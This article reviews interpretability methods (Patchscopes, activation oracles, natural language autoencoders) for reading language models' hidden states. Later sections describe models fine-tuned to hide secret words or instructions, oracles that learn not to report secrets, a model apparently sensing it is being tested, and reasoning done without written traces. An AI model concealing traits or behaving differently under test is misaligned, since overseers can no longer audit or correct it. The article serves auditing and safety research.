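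The test was deliberately easy. It used ten topics, including coffee, chess, yoga and San Francisco, and 210 prompts that leave room for almost any topic, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The four models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. Bhalla and colleagues see the results as a kind of upper limit on what the methods can do.

Of the four methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens did best, succeeding about 50% and 60% of the time while the text stayed close to its normal coherence. Intervening with a sparse autoencoder, even at a well-chosen strength, still led to the sentence "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree." Stronger interventions produced repetitive nonsense with every method.

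The probes identified which sentences contained a topic with 100% accuracy, on both the training data and new examples. But pushing the model in the direction a probe had learned was a poor way to make it bring up the topic. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes often picked up on accidental features of the training sentences. They attribute the problems with sparse autoencoders mostly to inaccurate labels. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee was sometimes about beans.

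Prompting the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods in the three models that could follow instructions. Prompting also generally worked better on three harder targets (religious references, gendered language and writing in French). No method that changed a model's internals worked consistently across these targets and models.

This counts heavily against current interpretability methods as a practical way to control a model, but less against using them for inspection. Prompting a model to mention coffee reveals nothing about how the model represents coffee, and prompting is little help in finding content that the model doesn't express. Bhalla and colleagues also tested only the two lenses, not any Patchscope that writes descriptions.

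Interventions are also an imperfect way to judge explanations because quite different internal changes can evidently produce the same behaviour. Even when sparse autoencoders and lenses both succeeded, they pushed the model's vectors in nearly perpendicular directions. Wang and Veitch also found that different changes could produce the same behaviour when they edited attention heads. A successful intervention is therefore consistent with several explanations, though a failed one is still a reason to doubt the explanation being tested.

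### Ghandeharioun's own statements

These papers are joint work, and some of their conclusions may be more her co-authors' than hers. What she has stated under her own name is brief. Ghandeharioun writes in her résumé that she studies the reasons behind models' predictions, the places where models keep what they know, and ways to limit what they generate. The titles of her talks show two recurring concerns, what interpretability can offer and where it misleads:

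| Date | Occasion | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google | When interpretability does (not) lead to better control |
| 27 July 2024 | Workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Vienna | Model Interpretability: from Illusions to Opportunities |
| 2024 | Oxford Machine Learning Summer School | AI Alignment via Interpretability: Illusions and Opportunities |
| 2024 | Harvard University | Grounded understanding and controlling (language) models |
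| 12 June 2025 | Language Technology Lab, Cambridge | Model Interpretability: from Illusions to Opportunities |

Ghandeharioun's fullest statement on inspection and safety is in the abstract of her Cambridge talk, *Model Interpretability* (2025). She writes that concerns remain about the misalignment of language models, such as when they generate misinformation or harmful text. She expects that understanding their internal representations can help explain the models' behaviour, "verify their alignment with human values", and reduce the harm when they make errors.

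Before presenting Patchscopes, Ghandeharioun planned to challenge "common misconceptions" about how hidden representations relate to behaviour. Her biography on the Google Research site, also used for the Cambridge talk, similarly describes her as "correcting collective misconceptions". She doesn't list the misconceptions in either place. Two obvious candidates are the beliefs that finding a fact in a model shows where to edit it and that a simplified picture of a model will hold on new data.

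She then calls Patchscopes "a powerful tool for qualitative analysis of how and why LLMs work and fail". Qualitative analysis can suggest what is going on inside a model and give a researcher something to test, but verifying that a model is aligned would take much more. She says that understanding can help with verification, but doesn't claim that Patchscopes can already verify alignment.

Her examples are mostly about diagnosing particular failures, and include two-step questions, the user personas, and cases in which a model misreads a word in its context. Michael Lepori, Michael Mozer and Ghandeharioun studied such misreadings in *Racing Thoughts* (2025). If a prompt says that John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, a model may wrongly answer that he can use a cash machine there. The researchers suggest that the last token sometimes takes in information from "bank" before the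 model has determined which kind of bank it is.

In the Patchscopes paper's impact statement, Ghandeharioun and her four co-authors say they hope people will examine models before deploying them, but they set no standard that a model would have to meet. In her talk abstract, profiles and résumé, Ghandeharioun takes no position on how great the risk from AI is, how soon much more capable systems will arrive or what governments should do.

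Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on reverse-engineering neural networks, has been more explicit about how far inspection can go. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), written in a personal capacity, he rejected an argument he had once accepted: that researchers should rely on interpretability to catch a deceptive AI because it could fake its answers but would find its internal states much harder to fake. He argues that interpretability has problems as serious as those of judging a model by its output. The tools make errors, models represent many concepts in overlapping form, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Without a breakthrough, he expects neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he recommends interpretability as one of several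 imperfect defences. Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) that his team had given up aiming for a complete understanding of models and turned to work it could test on concrete tasks. He and Ghandeharioun agree that looking inside a model is useful and that the results can mislead. But Nanda also forecasts how reliable interpretability will be and compares it with other safeguards, some of which he would try first, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Ghandeharioun does neither in her statements. Her hope that understanding can help verify alignment would conflict with his view only if she meant verification with near certainty, and she doesn't specify how certain it would have to be.

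## Later methods that turn hidden states into text, 2024 to 2026

A Patchscope uses a model that has not been trained to describe hidden states. Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao independently developed a similar method, *SelfIE* (March 2024), which patches a vector into an early layer of a model as it processes a prompt that leads it to explain the vector. Since late 2024, researchers have increasingly trained models to write such descriptions. The descriptions have improved, but the trained models often answer just as confidently when they are wrong.

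Some researchers used Patchscopes without modifying it. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun did so in *Racing Thoughts*, which compares language models' misreading of words such as "bank" to a race condition, a software fault in which one process reads a value before another has finished computing it. Biran and colleagues had earlier explained failures on two-step questions in much the same way.

### Training a model to read vectors

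One objection to having a model describe hidden states without extra training is that it was never trained on patched vectors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a copy of a model with no extra training wrote nonsense when they inserted a vector from a middle-to-late layer where the model expects an input token. This is a harder test than most Patchscopes involve, because they usually return a vector to the layer it came from. Models can evidently often handle that without extra training.

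In *LatentQA* (2024), Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt instead trained the model that describes the hidden representations. They generated conversations using system prompts, which are instructions that set a chat model's behaviour, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. They then trained the describing model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the hidden representations. They knew the right answers because they had the instructions.

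Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training so that the model could handle questions unlike those it had practised on. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about hidden representations that it receives as input. Theirs learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about system prompts, taken from LatentQA
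- yes/no questions based on seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true
- context prediction, in which the oracle receives the vectors of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and writes up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. The oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with a small set of additional weights. Training those weights for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one high-end chip.

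The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then one placeholder for each vector, then the question. A Patchscope overwrites the placeholder's vector. Karvonen and colleagues add to it, after the oracle's second layer:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the vector under inspection. Multiplying the fraction by $\|h_i\|$ keeps the direction of $v_i$ but gives it the length of $h_i$. They had tried overwriting, but the vectors then grew excessively during training.

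### Finding what a model hides

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to have a hidden trait. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B play the game Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. Other models decode and follow an instruction concealed in the prompt, or act on an assumption about the user's gender but deny having one. The oracles had been trained only on vectors from the models before this fine-tuning.

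| Test | What the oracle has to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | the secret word | 21% | 4%, best other method that looks inside the model |
| Concealed instruction | the instruction | 59% | 52%, best other method that looks inside the model |
| Harmful fine-tuning | what the model learned to do | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5, Activation Difference Lens |
| Invented people | facts learned in fine-tuning | about 14% | about 5%, untrained model |

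The oracle also did better on the gender test than the other methods that use the model's internals. In a simple method that uses only text, the researcher starts the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model complete it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tests with secrets and did worse on the third.

The harmful models had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. A score of 2 means that an auditing language model correctly named the subject of the training. The Activation Difference Lens, by Minder and colleagues, subtracts the original model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's and reads the difference partly with Patchscopes. It also uses *steering*, adding a vector during a run to push the model's output in some direction. Getting good results from the lens took about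 100 trial runs to set the steering strength, whereas the oracle received one fixed question.

Karvonen and colleagues use the name "Patchscopes" for a baseline that uses a plain model without the oracle's training. This baseline performed near chance on seven classification datasets, which they think probably reflects the format of the prompt more than a basic inability. A Patchscope built into a tuned method, however, did about as well as the oracle. Training clearly makes the method easier to use on a new question, but the size of its advantage over a well-designed Patchscope is uncertain.

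### Whether the answer comes from the vector

A description can be accurate without revealing anything that the text didn't already contain. The describing model may reconstruct the input from the vectors and answer from that text, or it may answer from its own general knowledge. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this with facts about invented people. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the facts, then gave it only a person's name and had a second model answer questions from the resulting vectors, so neither the input text nor general knowledge could supply the answer. Describing models trained in the LatentQA style did slightly better than chance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

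Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test because the original data was not public. Their version had 100 invented people with six attributes each, such as favourite food and favourite board game. The 14% in the table is for three open-weight models. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, though oracles with narrower training did about as well on that model.

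These scores are low, but it isn't clear how high they could have been. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but scored near chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. Their vectors for a name may not hold the facts in a stable form. In the 2025 study, probes trained on a related dataset scored only 25%.

The Taboo results are better evidence that oracles can report information that isn't in the text. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, took the vectors from a user's message such as "Hint me", before the model had given any hint. The secret word doesn't appear in that message, so an oracle that only reconstructed the text would always be wrong. All four oracles beat the 5% expected from guessing among the 20 words. However, some of the wrong answers were words copied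 from the user's message or the researcher's question. Oracles therefore sometimes report information that isn't in the text and sometimes copy words they were given, and it's impossible to tell which from a single answer.

### Confident answers

Karvonen and colleagues had warned that their oracle often guesses wrongly and was never trained to express doubt. Torrielli and colleagues measured this, using 6,000 Taboo samples for each oracle. They also forced the oracle to choose among the 20 possible words, by computing how probable it found each one:

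| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing among 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

When the researchers asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the Gemma 2 oracle answered "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Repeating the question and counting how often each answer came back worked much better. In one case, the secret word was "blue", and the Qwen3.6 oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer. Over twenty samples, it gave the right answer 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%.

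Choosing from a list helps because an oracle that answers freely often defaults to words such as "secret" or "password". For every oracle, at least 90% of the more confident half of its choices from the list were correct. But someone searching for an unknown hidden goal has no list, as Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge, and no examples with known answers for adjusting the confidence scores. They can still use agreement between repeated answers to decide which ones to check first.

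With oracles, as with Patchscopes, it is hard to choose a layer without known answers. When Torrielli and colleagues compared layers, the Qwen3.6 oracle was right 6% of the time with vectors from halfway through the model and 41% of the time with vectors from three quarters of the way through. They could pick the better layer because they knew the secret words.

Safety questions seem to be harder still. In 2026, Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested Karvonen and colleagues' Qwen3 oracles on safety-related tasks. About half of the free-form answers were too generic to check. Such answers can't mislead anyone very badly, but they give an auditor little to investigate.

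### Blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on the vectors of each copy. Each oracle was worse at reading its copy's secret word, which is what an auditor would want to know, than an oracle that had not trained on that copy's vectors.

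The effect was clearest for models that were trained only on the game and gave hints. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3 named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The oracle trained on a model whose secret was "leaf" was poor at reporting "leaf" but could still report "moon", even from a model that was hiding both words. With models trained to refuse all attempts to extract the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

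A probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's hidden representations at layer 33 far more often than chance. The probability of the right word recovered most when the researchers removed the oracle's trained changes from layers 18 to 23. The oracle had received the word but had learned not to report it, plausibly because a trace of "leaf" was present throughout its training and never helped it answer a training question.

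One precaution is to train the oracle on an earlier version of the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This works only if the hidden trait arose after that version, because an oracle trained on a model that already has the trait could learn to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva studied one model and five planted words, so it is unknown how often this happens with traits that arise in ordinary training.

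### Does a model explain itself best?

The Patchscopes results for the two Vicuna models suggested that a stronger model could describe a weaker one. By contrast, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

They trained several models to describe features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama 3.1 8B, using existing labels as the correct answers. Then they tested the models on new features and on full hidden representations, which were not in the training data. For features, a language model graded how well each description matched the label. For full representations, the score is the correlation between where a description implies the vector's direction should be active and where it is active. Both scores are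 multiplied by 100.

| Describing model | Features | Full representations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The much larger Llama was no better on features and clearly worse on full representations. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, did as well as the model itself, so the advantage seems to come from similar representations and doesn't require the same model. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained models to predict how patching a vector or deleting part of the input would change an answer.

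Surprisingly, the last row shows that Llama 3.1 8B, without any training for the task, described its own full representations better than the trained 70-billion-parameter model did. The 8B model's score is an upper bound, because Li and colleagues tried five strengths for each inserted vector and kept the best description. On features, training nearly doubled the score. The trained models learned from machine-written labels, and Bhalla and colleagues had found that labels for sparse autoencoders were often inaccurate.

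The two findings about stronger models can be reconciled partly because the tasks differed. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared descriptions of people and places with Wikipedia. Once Vicuna 13B had identified the subject, it could write a better description because it had more general knowledge to draw on. That knowledge helps less in describing which inputs activate a direction inside another model. Models of different sizes also have vectors of different lengths, so the vectors have to be converted. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 12.6 on full representations when it had to learn the conversion from scratch along with the task, and 33.8 when the conversion was trained beforehand. Part of the larger model's disadvantage therefore came from the conversion, and a better one might narrow the gap further.

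A stronger describing model may therefore be useful for naming what a vector refers to, if it is closely related to the model that produced the vector. Present evidence suggests that a trained copy of the original model is the safer choice for questions about that model's own workings.

### From experiments to audits

LatentQA and activation oracles can learn only from cases where researchers know something about what a vector contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two trained copies of the model under inspection. One copy, $V$, turns a vector $h$ into a description $z$. The other, $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average error:

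$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

A description that leaves out important information makes the vector harder to rebuild, but the formula doesn't require the description to be true or in readable English. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, then added a KL penalty like the one that Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had used for chatbots. The rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

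Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model had sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The method's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. These examples strongly support the description because anyone with access to the data could check them without the method.

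Other readings are harder to confirm. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested when it had not said so. There is no record of the model's beliefs to check these descriptions against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their frequency changed as expected. They appeared more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

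The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them with other methods.

Patchscopes had a modest documented influence on these methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite it with SelfIE as an earlier way of getting descriptions from models not trained to produce them. Karvonen and colleagues use it as a baseline but build directly on LatentQA. Adam Pearce worked on both Patchscopes and the natural language autoencoders.

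Interest in such tools has grown because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden representations directly. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.
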